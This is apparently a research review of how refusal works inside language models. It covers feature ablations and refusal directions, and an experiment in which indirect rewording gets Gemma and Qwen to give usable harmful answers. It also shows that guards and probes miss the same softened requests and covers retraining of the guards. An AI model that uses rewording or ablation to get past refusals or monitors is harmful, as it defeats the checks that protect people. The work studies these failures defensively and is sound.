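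One specific feature can be enough to make a model refuse a request it was already close to refusing. Gemma 2 2B normally answers a question about running a laboratory experiment on new bacteria. When researchers add a feature for infectious disease at about its maximum natural strength, the model refuses and cites the risk of creating a dangerous pathogen. Features can also count against refusal. When a request asks how to hug someone, a feature for sexual content pushes Gemma towards refusing, while features for greetings and friendly gestures seem to push the other way. This offsetting fits the sum rule but not the maximum rule. However, the prompts are hand-picked borderline cases, and the features are strong rather than faint.

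Yeo and colleagues tested the chain from harm to refusal more systematically in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each of seven categories of harm, they searched for the features that contributed most to refusal. Seven features in Gemma and ten in Llama were among the top contributors in every category. Multiplying these shared features by a negative number made the models give harmful answers much more often than doing the same to category-specific features, even those specific to the category being tested. In Llama, changing only the category-specific features had little effect.

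The specific features still mattered, because they fed the shared ones. When the team reversed the specific features, the shared features lost about half their strength:

| Measure | Model | Specific features reversed | Random features reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in shared refusal features | Gemma 2 2B | 48% | 5% |
| Fall in shared refusal features | Llama 3.1 8B | 51% | 19% |
| Fall in probability of the refusal opening "I" | Gemma 2 2B | 0.71 | 0.06 |
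| Fall in probability of the refusal opening "I" | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.37 | 0.04 |

The random sets were 100 times larger than the sets of specific features, so the contrast is convincing. But Yeo and colleagues reversed the specific features as a group, so the result doesn't show how they combine. The shared features might have lost several small contributions or one large one. The interpretation also depends on the team's decision to label the shared features as refusal and the others as harm, which they based on how the features behaved across categories. Not every selected feature had an obvious meaning.

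Their comparison of disguised and plainly worded requests gives a rough idea of how much the refusal features must weaken before a model gives a harmful answer. When a disguised request got a harmful answer, these features were on average 73% weaker in Gemma than for a plain version of the same request, and 40% weaker in Llama. When the disguise failed, they were 18% and 10% weaker. In Llama, a refusal signal at about 60% of its usual strength was therefore often too weak to produce a refusal. Llama's specific harm features were only 10% weaker when the disguise worked, so most of the loss seems to have occurred between recognising harm and refusing.

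### How much of the model's moral knowledge counts

If refusal depends on a sum of concepts, it matters how many of them have a substantial weight. Reblitz-Richardson examined this in the experiment that copied activity between matched requests, by copying a widening range of moral content. It covered up to 16 directions along which moral and neutral text differ. The share of the full effect that the first $k$ directions reproduce is:

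$$R(k) = \frac{\text{change after copying along the first } k \text{ directions}}{\text{change after copying all the activity}}$$

For OLMo-3-7B, Reblitz-Richardson calculated this share separately for the refusal signal and for a signal of moral judgment:

| Moral directions copied | Share of effect on moral judgment | Share of effect on refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 3% |
| 3 | 46% | 27% |
| 8 | 59% | 22% |
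| 16 | 66% | 24% |

Moral judgment keeps drawing on more content as the set of directions grows, while refusal levels off after three. The share for refusal never exceeds the 33% that a single harm direction supplies, so most of the wider moral content would have a weight near zero in a weighted sum. But the directions do not correspond to categories such as weapons and fraud, so OLMo-3 could still weigh several kinds of harm separately.

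The refusal figures come from only 42 pairs, 23 from an original run and 19 from a replication, and the 95% confidence interval for the last figure runs from 13% to 41%. There is no interval for the gap between the two columns. In a closely related comparison, judgment exceeded refusal by 21 points, with an interval from −7 to 39, which includes zero. Reblitz-Richardson estimates that resolving the difference would take about 140 pairs. The levelling-off appeared in the original run, but the 19 replication pairs were inconclusive on their own.

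A behavioural test provides even weaker evidence. It used similarly worded requests at five levels of severity, from setting a monthly budget to laundering money. From the mildest level to the most severe, OLMo-3 refused 0%, 17%, 0%, 17% and 17% of requests. The 17% figures appear to represent one refusal in six requests, too small a sample to distinguish a threshold from a gradual rise. The results do suggest that OLMo-3 responds weakly to bad intent when the wording is mild, since it refused 62% of a separate set of harmful requests.

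In Llama-3.1-8B, refusal draws on moral content about as much as judgment does, with shares of 85% and 79% at layer 12. Reblitz-Richardson checked whether this moral content just reflected different kinds of harm. Four harm directions captured only 21% of the moral content that drove refusal, slightly less than the 24% captured by four directions for positive and negative sentiment. So Llama's refusals appear to depend on moral content beyond harm.

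The two models differ less when compared at the same layer. At layer 12, OLMo-3's shares were 43% for refusal and 53% for judgment, a gap of 10 points. Qwen2.5-7B fell in between, with 54% for refusal against 38% for a single harm direction, but 19 pairs were too few to tell whether it uses moral content as broadly as Llama.

One calculation from the original OLMo-3 pairs gives more direct evidence on whether the effects of different concepts add up or only the largest counts. Copying only moral content moved the refusal signal by 0.028, copying everything else moved it by 0.064, and copying both together moved it by 0.083. The separate effects sum to 0.092, which is 1.10 times the joint effect (interval 0.91 to 1.35). If only the larger effect counted, this ratio would be about 1.44, just outside the interval.

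This is only modest evidence for addition, because small changes add up in almost any smooth system, even one with a sharp threshold elsewhere, and because "everything else" is not a harmful concept.

The refusal signal comes from many small contributions. The top attention head supplied 11.7% of the effect specific to refusal, the top ten supplied 45%, and it took 67 heads to reach 80%. None of the top ten carried a clean signal of harm or moral content. Because a layer adds its heads' outputs, the last stage of the decision is a sum, but an earlier stage could still select only the strongest danger signal and pass it to all of those heads.

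### Several directions that cause refusal

Joad and colleagues' mixed direction, which removed refusals across categories, already suggested that refusal has several contributors. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for such contributors directly. They used an optimisation procedure to find directions that cause refusal when added and stop it when removed, while leaving answers to harmless requests largely unchanged. They then looked for sets of directions $b_1, \dots, b_N$, all at right angles, whose mixtures have the same effects:

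$$r = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i\, b_i, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

The mixtures form a cone in activation space. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones with up to five dimensions in every model they tested from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. The weakest mixtures became less effective as the number of dimensions rose, but the decline was smaller in larger Qwen models.

This result fits the sum rule, but it doesn't show that a model's own concepts of weapons or fraud combine this way. It fits because a mixture of length one with equal amounts of four directions has a strength of only 0.5 along each, and under a maximum rule, four signals at half strength would be no more effective than one signal at half strength. However, the procedure selected directions partly because their mixtures worked, so the result shows only that such directions exist. The team also didn't test whether a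 single direction at half strength would have caused the same refusals.

Directions at right angles can still affect each other. Removing one changed how strongly the activations expressed another in later layers, much as category residuals changed general harm. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore introduced a stricter condition, *representational independence*, which two directions meet if removing either one leaves the activations' cosine similarity with the other unchanged at every layer. They found several such directions. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of them together stopped more refusals, with diminishing returns, and removing four or more worked better than removing the usual difference-in-means direction.

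Removing concept directions is a poor way to test whether refusal depends on the sum of the concept activations or only on the largest one, because both rules predict that removing more directions will stop more refusals. Under the sum rule, each removal lowers the total until it falls below the threshold, while under the maximum rule, a request that strongly activates several concepts stays above the threshold until all of them are removed.

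The results of removal experiments also vary a lot between models. In an older Qwen model, Joad and colleagues found that removing the direction for one category stopped from 1% to 74% of refusals, depending on the category, while removing the mixed direction stopped 87%. The range was much narrower in Gemma 2 9B. They also found that some features seemed to represent harm when the prompts were harmful, and missing abilities when the prompts asked for things the model couldn't do. A feature that looks like a specific harmful concept may therefore represent something broader.

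### Interactions and features that stay silent

*Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* looks for interactions between features that a plain sum leaves out. For each of 861 harmful prompts, it searches for a set of features whose removal turns a refusal into a harmful answer. It finds one for 70% of the prompts in Llama 3.1 8B and 33% in Gemma 2 2B.

The team then trained a *factorization machine*, whose score has the same form as the sum with interaction terms at the start of this section. It gives each feature $i$ a short list of numbers $v_i$ and sets $u_{ij} = v_i \cdot v_j$, so it does not have to learn a separate weight for every pair. Llama gave harmful answers to 330 of 372 prompts when the team removed features selected with the factorization machine, but to only 101 when they removed features selected by the size of their weights in an ordinary linear classifier. The team concluded that features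 interact in a fundamentally non-linear way.

The comparison doesn't fully support that conclusion. The team chose the factorization machine's features for their similarity to features already known to affect refusal, but didn't do this for the linear method. That choice, rather than the interaction terms, could explain the better result. The team also trained the factorization machine to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones, not refused prompts from answered ones, so its interactions might help recognise harm without playing any part in the model's refusals. A fairer test would start both methods from the same known features.

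Many of the features whose removal helped to stop refusal were initially inactive (77 of 110 in Llama and 1,656 of 2,538 in Gemma). Removing the full set led to harmful answers on about 600 prompts in Llama and about 280 in Gemma, but removing only the active features reduced those numbers to 372 and 103. Apparently, removing the active features caused inactive ones to become active and restore the refusal. No fixed set of weights on the original feature strengths can describe this redundancy, because a feature with a strength of zero contributes nothing to a sum or a maximum.

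These backups probably don't detect specific harms, at least in Llama. After the active features were removed, 74% of the silent ones switched on at tokens outside the user's request, nearly all at the marker that opens the text. That marker comes before the request, so features there can't respond to what the user asks, though they could make the model more or less willing to refuse in general. Their activation might also be a side effect of the intervention. Yeo and colleagues excluded this marker from their own analysis because its activations are abnormally large and they found them uninformative.

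In Gemma, the silent features switched on at a wider range of tokens, and some seemed to relate to harm. Raising them at the opening marker made the model describe meditation as potentially harmful and, at higher strengths, refuse to discuss it, so they can contribute to refusal. However, the experiments removed features completely, and there is no evidence that the silent features also switch on when a user's faint wording leaves the main features partly active, which is the case that matters for partial activation.

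It is also unclear how many of these features represent harmful concepts. Most of the features found in the initial search concerned programming and punctuation, according to automated descriptions. The team assigned Llama's features to categories of harm based on the prompts that activated them, but these labels matched the majority view of three human annotators only 13% of the time.

### Do faint signs of harm add up?

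The sum rule fits this evidence better than the maximum rule. Harmless context can apparently offset harmful features, and the one rough check of additivity in OLMo-3 supports addition. Zhang and colleagues' finding that an unrelated harm word raised refusal of harmful prompts also supports it, because the word seems to have added to the harm the prompt already expressed. But a word such as "bomb" may be a stronger sign of harm than the prompt itself, and then the maximum rule would also predict more refusals.

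None of the studies discussed here activates two weak harmful concepts together and compares the result with each concept alone. Such a test would be fairly simple with Park and colleagues' category vectors. Researchers could find a strength at which each vector alone rarely causes refusal, then add both at those strengths. The noisy threshold from earlier, with $t = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.2$, shows what to expect if each concept has a score of 0.7:

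| Rule | One concept | Both concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 7% | 98% |
| Maximum, with the same noise for both concepts | 7% | 7% |
| Maximum, with separate noise for each concept | 7% | 13% |

The last row may be misleading. Two concepts give noise two chances to push a score over the threshold, so refusals rise a little even though the concepts' scores are never summed. A small increase would therefore be weak evidence for the sum rule. The test would also need a control that replaces one of the two harmful concepts with a harmless direction of the same length, since adding a larger vector may disrupt the model whatever the vector represents.

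Another problem with using whole category vectors is that they all contain general harm. Adding two of them would add general harm twice, which alone might increase refusals. A comparison with residuals would show whether the specific parts also add up, although later layers may turn those into general harm too.

A model could also combine the two rules by ignoring any concept below a low cut-off and adding up the rest. With a cut-off of 0.35, concepts at 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3 would total 0.8 instead of 1.1, so a model with a refusal threshold of 1 would answer. Several moderate signs of harm could still trigger a refusal under this rule, but any number of very faint ones would have no effect. Sparse autoencoders are badly suited to testing this because many of them apply their own cut-offs, so researchers would have to add the concepts' directions to the activations at several strengths.

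## Requests that state their aim only indirectly

Rewording a request is a more natural way to weaken a harmful concept's activation than changing the activation directly, and any user can do it. Karne's experiment with three levels of explicitness is the most direct test of whether a model gives dangerous help when it represents a request as only weakly harmful. It covers the wording, the model's activations and the content of the answers for the same requests.

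### How Karne varied the wording

The 647 requests came from three public collections of harmful prompts: 286 from StrongREJECT, 193 from Aegis 2.0 and 168 from HarmBench. Each request had an indirect version that implied its aim, a direct version that stated it plainly and a blunt version that stated it without softening it. A language model rated how plainly the original text stated its aim, kept it as the version at that level and wrote the other two.

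Two models, one of which had also done the rewriting, scored each version's explicitness from 1 to 10 and checked that the aim had not changed. The scores averaged 3.3 for the indirect versions, 6.2 for the direct ones and 9.1 for the blunt ones. Two people then checked 100 sets of three. They judged that the versions made the same request in 97% and 100% of sets, and picked the indirect version as the least explicit in 88% and 83%. They put all three in the intended order in only 38% and 33% of sets, compared with 17% expected from guessing. Most of the errors came from ranking the direct version as more explicit than the blunt one. The contrast between indirect wording and the other two is therefore much better supported than the contrast between direct and blunt.

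The rewriting model wrote nearly all the indirect versions, so its style might have affected the results. But it also wrote 312 of the blunt versions, and Gemma-4-31B refused at least 300 of those. Length doesn't explain the results either, because although the indirect versions were the longest, the direct ones were the shortest and still got more answers than the blunt ones. A more important limit is that Karne dropped 67 of the original 714 requests, including 29, mostly biological, that the rewriting model refused to handle. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about some of the most dangerous subjects.

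### How often the models answered

Karne sampled Gemma's replies at a temperature of 1 with reasoning mode off, and repeated the test on Qwen3-32B. Karne counted a request as answered if at least one reply in eight was compliant.

| Wording | Answered by Gemma-4-31B | Answered by Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect | 340 (52.6%) | 482 (74.5%) |
| Direct | 71 (11.0%) | 114 (17.6%) |
| Blunt | 12 (1.9%) | 27 (4.2%) |

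Gemma refused 344 requests in their blunt form but answered them in a softer one. I call these the flipped requests. Gemma answered 284 of them only in the indirect form. The pattern held in all three collections and in every category of harm, although the share of indirect requests that Gemma answered ranged from 37% for sexual content to 69% for fraud and other non-violent crime.

Two automated graders compared the answers with the original requests. For 297 of the 344 flipped requests (86%), both graders rated at least one answer harmful. Those 297 requests are 46% of the full set, so Karne's statement that softer wording gets a harmful answer for over half the requests is slightly too strong.

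Counting a request as answered if at least one of eight replies answers it also makes the model look more compliant than it would to someone who asks once. A request that Gemma answers only 8.3% of the time has an even chance of counting as answered. From the counts alone, the average chance that a single reply answers an indirect request could be anywhere from 6.6%, if each of the 340 requests counted as answered got one answer, to 52.6%, if each got eight. The rule matters most for requests near a noisy threshold, where repeated attempts help get an answer. At the same temperature, Larsen found that a single reply from Llama 3.1 8B matched the label based on many samples 90.3% of the time. Replies were slightly more consistent for prompts with obvious harm words.

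However, chance can't explain the difference between wordings. Under random variation alone, Gemma would answer about as many requests only in their blunt form as only in their indirect form, but it answered just 12 blunt requests in total.

### What happened to the harm reading

For the harm reading, Karne used a direction from the last token of the request, as Zhao and colleagues had done. For the refusal reading, Karne used a direction from the last marker before the reply. Both directions came from contrasting harmful and harmless prompts. Karne did not check whether adding or removing the refusal direction changed Gemma's refusals. The unit for the readings below is the standard deviation of the readings for 10,000 ordinary harmless prompts from real ChatGPT conversations.

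| Wording | Outcome | Requests | Harm reading | Refusal reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect | Answered | 340 | +1.22 | +2.51 |
| Indirect | Refused | 307 | +3.06 | +6.27 |
| Direct | Answered | 71 | +1.54 | +3.09 |
| Direct | Refused | 576 | +3.86 | +7.49 |
| Blunt | Answered | 12 | +1.52 | +2.89 |
| Blunt | Refused | 635 | +4.90 | +8.26 |

The readings are roughly what a threshold would produce. Answered requests had low harm readings at every level of explicitness, and even the 12 blunt requests that Gemma answered had an average harm reading of only +1.5. For the 284 requests that Gemma refused in direct form and answered in indirect form, the harm reading fell by 2.35 and the refusal reading by 4.95. For all 344 requests that flipped from refused to answered, the harm reading fell by 3.80 and the refusal reading by 5.70 between the blunt version and the softest answered one.

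In a rough comparison of group averages, softening the wording from blunt to indirect lowered the harm reading by only about 1.5 for requests that did not flip, a smaller drop than for those that did. Gemma had not represented the flipped requests as milder from the start, since their blunt versions had an average reading of about 5.0, compared with 4.6 for the others.

The answered indirect requests illustrate partial activation. Their average harm reading was about a quarter of that for refused blunt requests. Half of them were below +1.09, a level that 10% of the ordinary harmless prompts exceeded. A threshold low enough to catch that half would also catch more than 10% of the harmless prompts.

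A strict threshold on the harm reading still doesn't accurately separate the refused indirect requests from the answered ones. With a cut-off of +2.11, which 99% of the harmless prompts stay below, 24% of the answered indirect requests are above the cut-off and 34% of the refused ones are below it, so it misclassifies 29% of all indirect requests. A cut-off chosen the same way for the refusal reading misclassifies about 17%.

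Karne's confidence intervals give another estimate of the overlap. If the readings are roughly normally distributed, a refused indirect request has a higher harm reading than an answered one about 78% of the time, and a higher refusal reading about 96% of the time. Both figures are somewhat higher than the typical figures Mishra and colleagues found at the same two positions. The harm reading clearly helps predict refusal, but either noise or a second step must explain the remaining variation.

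The evidence from Gemma is also only correlational, because Karne never changed its activations. Rewording a request changes its vocabulary, length and framing at once. Some indirect versions used a fictional or hypothetical frame, which might weaken the connection between recognising harm and refusing, as Chowdhury and colleagues found for roleplay. The harm reading could then fall alongside refusal without being the main reason the model refuses less.

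A causal test would change an indirect request's harm reading to match that of its blunt version, leave the rest of the activation unchanged, and check whether the model then refused. For comparison, it would also need to make a change of the same size in a random direction. Reblitz-Richardson's copying experiments used the opposite kind of pairs, with similar wording but different aims. They suggest that the harm reading is probably part of the cause of refusal, but not all of it.

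### Is an indirect request merely a milder one?

Karne's graders judged each answer against the original request, and so did two people who were not told that the model might have seen different wording. One of the two judged 198 of 198 answers to flipped requests usable for the original purpose, and the other 194 of 200. This grading partly answers the objection that Gemma was right to answer the indirect versions because they asked for something milder. The two people were not allowed to look anything up, so their ratings show that the answers addressed the original request, but not that the advice would work.

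An answer can also be dangerous without giving detailed steps. In *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) wrote benign, ambiguous and malicious versions of 115 tasks and tested 20 models on them. For the ambiguous versions, a grader found 58% of answers given in general terms unsafe, compared with 52% of direct answers and 19% of answers where the model first turned the request into a safer task.

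Indirect wording is also weaker evidence of bad intent, because a novelist or a worried relative might use it too. This second version of the objection is harder to answer. Karne's grading shows that the answers would help someone with the harmful aim, but not that most people who send such requests have that aim. If most of them don't, refusing every indirect request would cause a lot of over-refusal.

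I think this justifies some help, but not the help that Gemma gave. A model can discuss an ambiguous subject and leave out what would make the answer useful for harm. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a training method based on this idea, which assesses whether the output is safe instead of what the user intends. By that standard, a model fails if it gives a usable answer to the original harmful request, however the user worded the request.

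Sensible judgments about intent should also stay the same when only the phrasing changes. Uppaal and colleagues tested five phrasings of each ambiguous request, all meant to preserve its ambiguity. On average, models responded safely to all five phrasings for 53% of requests, unsafely to all five for 21%, and with a mixture for 25%. Random sampling may explain some of the mixed results, but the inconsistency makes it harder to argue that models carefully assess the user's likely intent before answering indirect requests.

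Some of these failures had causes other than missing the risk. For each ambiguous prompt that had led to an unsafe response, the team showed the model the prompt again and asked whether it called for an unrestricted answer, a limited answer or a refusal. Some models mostly chose an unrestricted answer. Others, notably GPT-5.4, more often recognised that the prompt called for limits they had not kept to. A weak harm reading could explain the first pattern but not easily the second.

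### How far to trust the graders

Karne's refusal counts are more reliable than the harm grades. On 300 responses, the two annotators agreed almost perfectly, with a *kappa* of 0.95 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). Their agreement with the judge model was lower, at 0.60 and 0.63. In most of the disagreements, the judge called a response a deflection and the annotators called it harmful help, so the judge probably undercounted answered requests.

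In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), two judge models also agreed more on refusals than on unsafe answers. Across two sets of responses, kappa was about 0.95 for refusals but only 0.47 and 0.21 for unsafe answers. In a pilot, changing the judge raised the overall rate of answers judged unsafe from 6.4% to 17.4%, but the main difference between conditions only moved from 11.5 to 9.9 percentage points. If that holds more widely, Karne's contrast between wordings is more reliable than the exact 86% figure.

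The two harm graders make different kinds of mistakes. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) compared the verdicts of one of them, the HarmBench classifier, with one researcher's labels for 1,040 responses. The classifier missed 21 of the 48 successful attacks and wrongly counted six other responses as successful. Many of the misses were answers to requests for misinformation. Karne's 86% could be too low if the classifier missed successful attacks there too.

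The other grader used the StrongREJECT criteria, and related evidence suggests that it overcounted harmful responses. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) had people label 6,642 responses that a StrongREJECT judge had flagged as harmful, and they agreed with the judge on only 1,437. Other judges, including HarmBench's, often did little better than chance on a balanced subset. These were hard cases because one judge had already flagged them all, and many came from attacks that can distort a model's output. Karne's requests were in ordinary prose, which is probably easier to judge.

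Still, requiring both graders to agree offers limited protection against false alarms. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that judges were sometimes wrong even when they agreed almost unanimously. Drawing several responses also makes a false alarm more likely. If a judge wrongly and independently flagged 5% of harmless replies, it would flag at least one of eight such replies 34% of the time. The study therefore recommends collecting several flagged responses for each request instead of stopping at one. Karne's human check makes it unlikely that false alarms explain most of the result, but I would not put much weight on the precise share of harmful answers.

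### Why separate monitors miss the same requests

Developers often place a *monitor* in front of a model to catch requests that the model might wrongly answer. Karne tested seven monitors. Four were *guards*, separate language models that label a prompt's text as safe or unsafe. The other three used Gemma's activations. Two of those were *probes*, small classifiers trained on activations, and the third was a version of Zhao and colleagues' Latent Guard. Karne set each monitor to flag 1% of ordinary harmless prompts.

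| Monitor | Refused indirect requests flagged | Answered indirect requests flagged | Flipped requests missed (of 344) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 26% | 4% | 321 |
| Qwen3Guard | 55% | 26% | 245 |
| WildGuard | 63% | 47% | 177 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 63% | 55% | 153 |
| Linear probe | 67% | 21% | 270 |
| Attention probe | 71% | 22% | 259 |
| Latent Guard | 66% | 24% | 261 |

Every monitor was better at catching requests that Gemma refused anyway. For Latent Guard, this follows almost directly from its design, because it sets a threshold on Gemma's harm reading, which is low for the requests Gemma answered. That doesn't explain the guards' results, since they never receive Gemma's activations. Some requests may be hard for any system to recognise, which would produce shared failures. But all four guards also flagged the same requests less often as their wording became softer. Llama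 Guard 3, for example, flagged 94% of the blunt versions and 15% of the indirect ones. Inside Qwen3Guard, the harm reading for the flipped requests fell by 2.1 standard deviations between the blunt version and the one that Gemma answered.

The most likely explanation is that the model and its monitors learned to recognise harm from similar, mostly explicit examples. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found strong signs of this in probes in *False Sense of Security*. They replaced the harmful content of requests with something harmless and kept the sentence structure. Probes that had been nearly perfect on the original test data still labelled most of the altered requests malicious, classifying only 8% to 37% correctly. When the team also paraphrased the altered requests from two of the four test sets, accuracy recovered to between 83% and 100%. The probes had apparently learned the phrasing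 of harmful requests as much as their content.

Guards have trouble with implied harm in other settings too. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) tested them on hateful messages that avoid open abuse. The balanced accuracy of the larger Qwen3Guard model ranged from 0.54 to 0.84 across languages, where 0.5 is chance.

Combining monitors would help more if their mistakes were unrelated. Karne tested all 21 pairs, limiting each pair to flagging 1% of harmless prompts in total. In fifteen pairs, both monitors missed the same request more often than they would if their mistakes were independent. No pair did better than the best single monitor when a flag from either monitor was enough to flag the request. This is partly because each monitor in a pair needs a stricter threshold to keep the pair's false alarm rate at 1%.

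### Steering a guard with explicitness

To test whether explicitness itself affects a guard's verdict, Karne steered Qwen3Guard. The *explicitness direction* was the average change in activations from the indirect to the blunt version of a request, calculated on half of the requests. Karne then added it to the activations for indirect requests in the other half that Gemma had answered:

$$h' = h + \alpha\, s\, e$$

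Here $h$ is the original activation, $e$ is the unit vector in the explicitness direction, $s$ is the average size of the change from indirect to blunt, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. The request's text stayed the same. The table shows the share of requests that the guard flagged.

| Direction added | $\alpha = 0$ | $\alpha = 0.2$ | $\alpha = 0.5$ | $\alpha = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
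| Explicitness | 26% | 57% | 91% | 100% |
| Explicitness without its harm component | 26% | 40% | 57% | 85% |
| Explicitness from harmless requests | 26% | 47% | 70% | 96% |
| Random | 26% | 28% | 28% | 26% |

Pushing in a random direction had almost no effect, so the guard was responding to something specific in the explicitness direction. Removing the component along the guard's harm direction from the explicitness push left about half of the effect at moderate strengths, even though the harm reading then barely changed. The guard's verdict therefore depends on more than the harm reading.

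Karne calculated the direction in the third row from blunt and indirect versions of 450 harmless requests, yet it was nearly as effective as the direction from harmful ones. At full strength it also raised the guard's harm reading by 3.8 standard deviations, slightly more than the 3.3 from the harmful-request direction. The direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts in this guard seems to measure bluntness as well as harm.

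This is causal evidence about one guard, and Gemma may work differently. Karne also steered only harmful requests, so it is unclear whether bluntness alone would make the guard flag a harmless request or whether it has an effect only when there is already some sign of harm. The flag rates rise smoothly, but they are averages over many requests, and each request could still switch abruptly from unflagged to flagged.

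### Retraining a guard to look past wording

If monitors treat explicitness as a sign of harm, training on examples that separate the two should help. Karne fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on 450 of the harmful requests and tested it on the other 197. Of these, Gemma had answered 105 in their indirect form, and 88 were flipped requests. Each version of the guard used a threshold at which it flagged 1% of ordinary harmless prompts.

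| Training data | Answered indirect requests caught | Flipped requests missed | Harmless indirect requests flagged | Safe XSTest questions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 24% | 78% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Harmful requests in original wording | 42% | 57% | 0.2% | 13.7% |
| Harmful requests in three wordings | 98% | 0% | 16.1% | 11.2% |
| Harmful and harmless requests in three wordings | 89% | 6% | 1.1% | 9.4% |

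The highest catch rate, 98%, came from training on all three wordings of the harmful requests alongside ordinary harmless prompts. But the guard had learned to treat indirectness as a sign of harm, and flagged 16.1% of harmless requests in indirect wording. Adding three wordings of harmless requests largely removed this problem but lowered the catch rate to 89%. The 89% is the better result, because the guard could no longer succeed just by recognising indirect wording or the rewriting model's style. It also caught more harmful requests on 24 test sets not used in training, averaging 55% compared with 44% before.

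The retrained guard still wrongly flagged 9.4% of XSTest's safe questions, which contain words such as "kill". Karne cut this to 4.8% by adding harmless requests that contain such words, again in three wordings, and by penalising the guard for changing its earlier judgments of harmless prompts. The guard still caught 88% of the indirect requests that had been answered.

Karne also tried a more obvious remedy, adding 1,350 safe but suspicious-looking prompts from OR-Bench to the training data, but this made the guard miss more harmful requests. When the harmful requests in the training data kept their original wording, the share of answered indirect requests that the guard caught fell from 42% to 4%. When the training data included both sets of rewrites, the guard caught about as many of these requests as before, but its average catch rate on persuasively worded harmful requests from unseen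 test sets fell from 36% to 4%. OR-Bench prompts are often indirect and close to harmful subjects, so a guard that sees them only with a "safe" label can learn to ignore harm in requests written that way.

Retraining also changed the guard's internal harm reading. Before retraining, the indirect requests that Gemma refused had readings 0.72 standard deviations higher than those it answered. After training on both sets of rewrites, the gap was 0.12, mainly because the readings for the answered requests had risen from +2.2 to +5.1. Some of these requests were in the training data, which probably makes the result look better than it would on new requests. Llama Guard 3 showed a similar pattern of catch rates, but it wrongly flagged many more of XSTest's safe questions. Karne retrained only guards, so it is unknown whether the same data would raise Gemma's own harm readings for indirect requests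 or make it refuse them.

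## Whether the harm reading follows danger or wording

A threshold on the harm reading protects people only if the reading measures how dangerous a request is. If it measures wording instead, the model will refuse harmless requests that sound alarming and answer dangerous ones that sound mild, wherever the threshold is set.

A harm reading could separate harmful prompts from harmless ones by following either their danger or their wording. In GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, Reblitz-Richardson found that the average harm readings of the two groups were 5.0 standard deviations apart. But harmful and harmless test prompts also differ in wording. Wang and colleagues trained a simple classifier that only counts words and short phrases, and it distinguished the harmful from the harmless prompts in the usual datasets with 84% to 100% accuracy. To find out whether the reading follows danger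 or wording, researchers have to vary one and hold the other fixed.

### Harmful requests without alarming words

In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) sorted existing prompts by whether they were harmful and whether they sounded alarming. The harmful prompts came from AdvBench, a public set of instructions, and Kwon divided them using a fixed list of alarming words in eight categories, such as violence, drugs and fraud. The harmless prompts that sound alarming were XSTest's safe questions, although many contain no word from the list. The plain harmless prompts came from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. Kwon settled the word list and the groups before looking at any results.

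The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-1.5B, with 120 prompts in each group. The harm score, which runs from 0 to 1, comes from a probe trained on AdvBench and Alpaca prompts.

| Prompts | Refused | Average harm score |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, with alarming words | 100% | 0.983 |
| Harmful, without alarming words | 100% | 0.982 |
| Harmless, alarming | 59% | 0.225 |
| Harmless, plain | 8% | 0.035 |

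Qwen refused every harmful prompt, with or without alarming words, so that comparison could not show whether the words make refusal of harmful prompts more likely. Kwon therefore repeated the test on SmolLM2, a small model that refuses less. It refused 66% of harmful prompts with alarming words, 59% of harmful prompts without them, and 12% of harmless prompts with them. The seven-point gap between the first two rates could easily be chance. If these groups also had 120 prompts each, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about −5 to 19 points.

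Kwon also fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how much each property adds to the log-odds of refusal. In Qwen, harm had a weight of 5.12 and alarming wording 2.20. The harm weight means little, because a standard regression makes it infinite when the model refuses every harmful prompt. The finite value probably reflects a penalty on large weights. SmolLM2's weights, 2.83 for harm and 0.55 for alarming wording, are more informative. They correspond to multiplying the odds of refusal by about 17 and about 1.7.

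Kwon concludes that refusal depends mainly on harm and only secondarily on alarming words. There is good evidence that these models don't need alarming words to refuse, but weaker evidence that they respond to harm itself. Kwon relies mostly on comparing the two AdvBench groups because they share a source and a style. But both groups are harmful, so comparing them can't show that harm matters. The comparisons that do vary harm also switch to a different dataset.

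Kwon's probe may give both harmful groups a score of 0.98 partly because it responds to how AdvBench prompts are written. When Wang and colleagues replaced the harmful content of AdvBench prompts with something harmless, probes trained on the same two datasets still labelled 74% to 79% of the altered prompts harmful.

Probes also differ in how much they depend on wording. Wang and colleagues report that theirs wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's safe questions as harmful, whereas Kwon's gave those questions a low average score. Probes trained on other collections of harmful prompts flagged between 0.4% and 43% of AdvBench prompts as harmful. A probe's output therefore can't be assumed to show how the model itself represents harm, since the model may use information that the probe ignores.

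Wang and colleagues argue that models understand harm, because three of them classified 96.5% to 100% of prompts correctly when asked directly. But this test used the original datasets, where counting words also classifies prompts well. Asking the models about the altered prompts would have been a better test.

### Mild words and unstated aims

Kwon and Karne changed different things in their requests, although their results seem to conflict. Karne made requests less explicit, so that the reader has to infer the aim, and Gemma answered far more of them. But a request can state its aim plainly without any alarming word, as two of Kwon's harmful prompts do. One asks how best to destroy a boss's car and the other is about committing insider trading, and neither contains a word from the list.

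A simple formula shows how both results could hold. Let $d$ be the danger of a request, $e$ its explicitness and $v$ its use of alarming vocabulary, and suppose the harm reading is

$$h = \beta_d\, d + \beta_e\, e + \beta_v\, v$$

In an invented example, the harm reading is a weighted sum of danger, explicitness and alarming vocabulary, with weights of 1, 2 and 0.2, and the threshold for refusal is 2. A dangerous request with all three values at 1 has a reading of 3.2. Removing the alarming words lowers the reading to 3.0, and the model still refuses. If explicitness also drops to 0.2, the reading falls to 1.4 and the model answers, although the request is just as dangerous.

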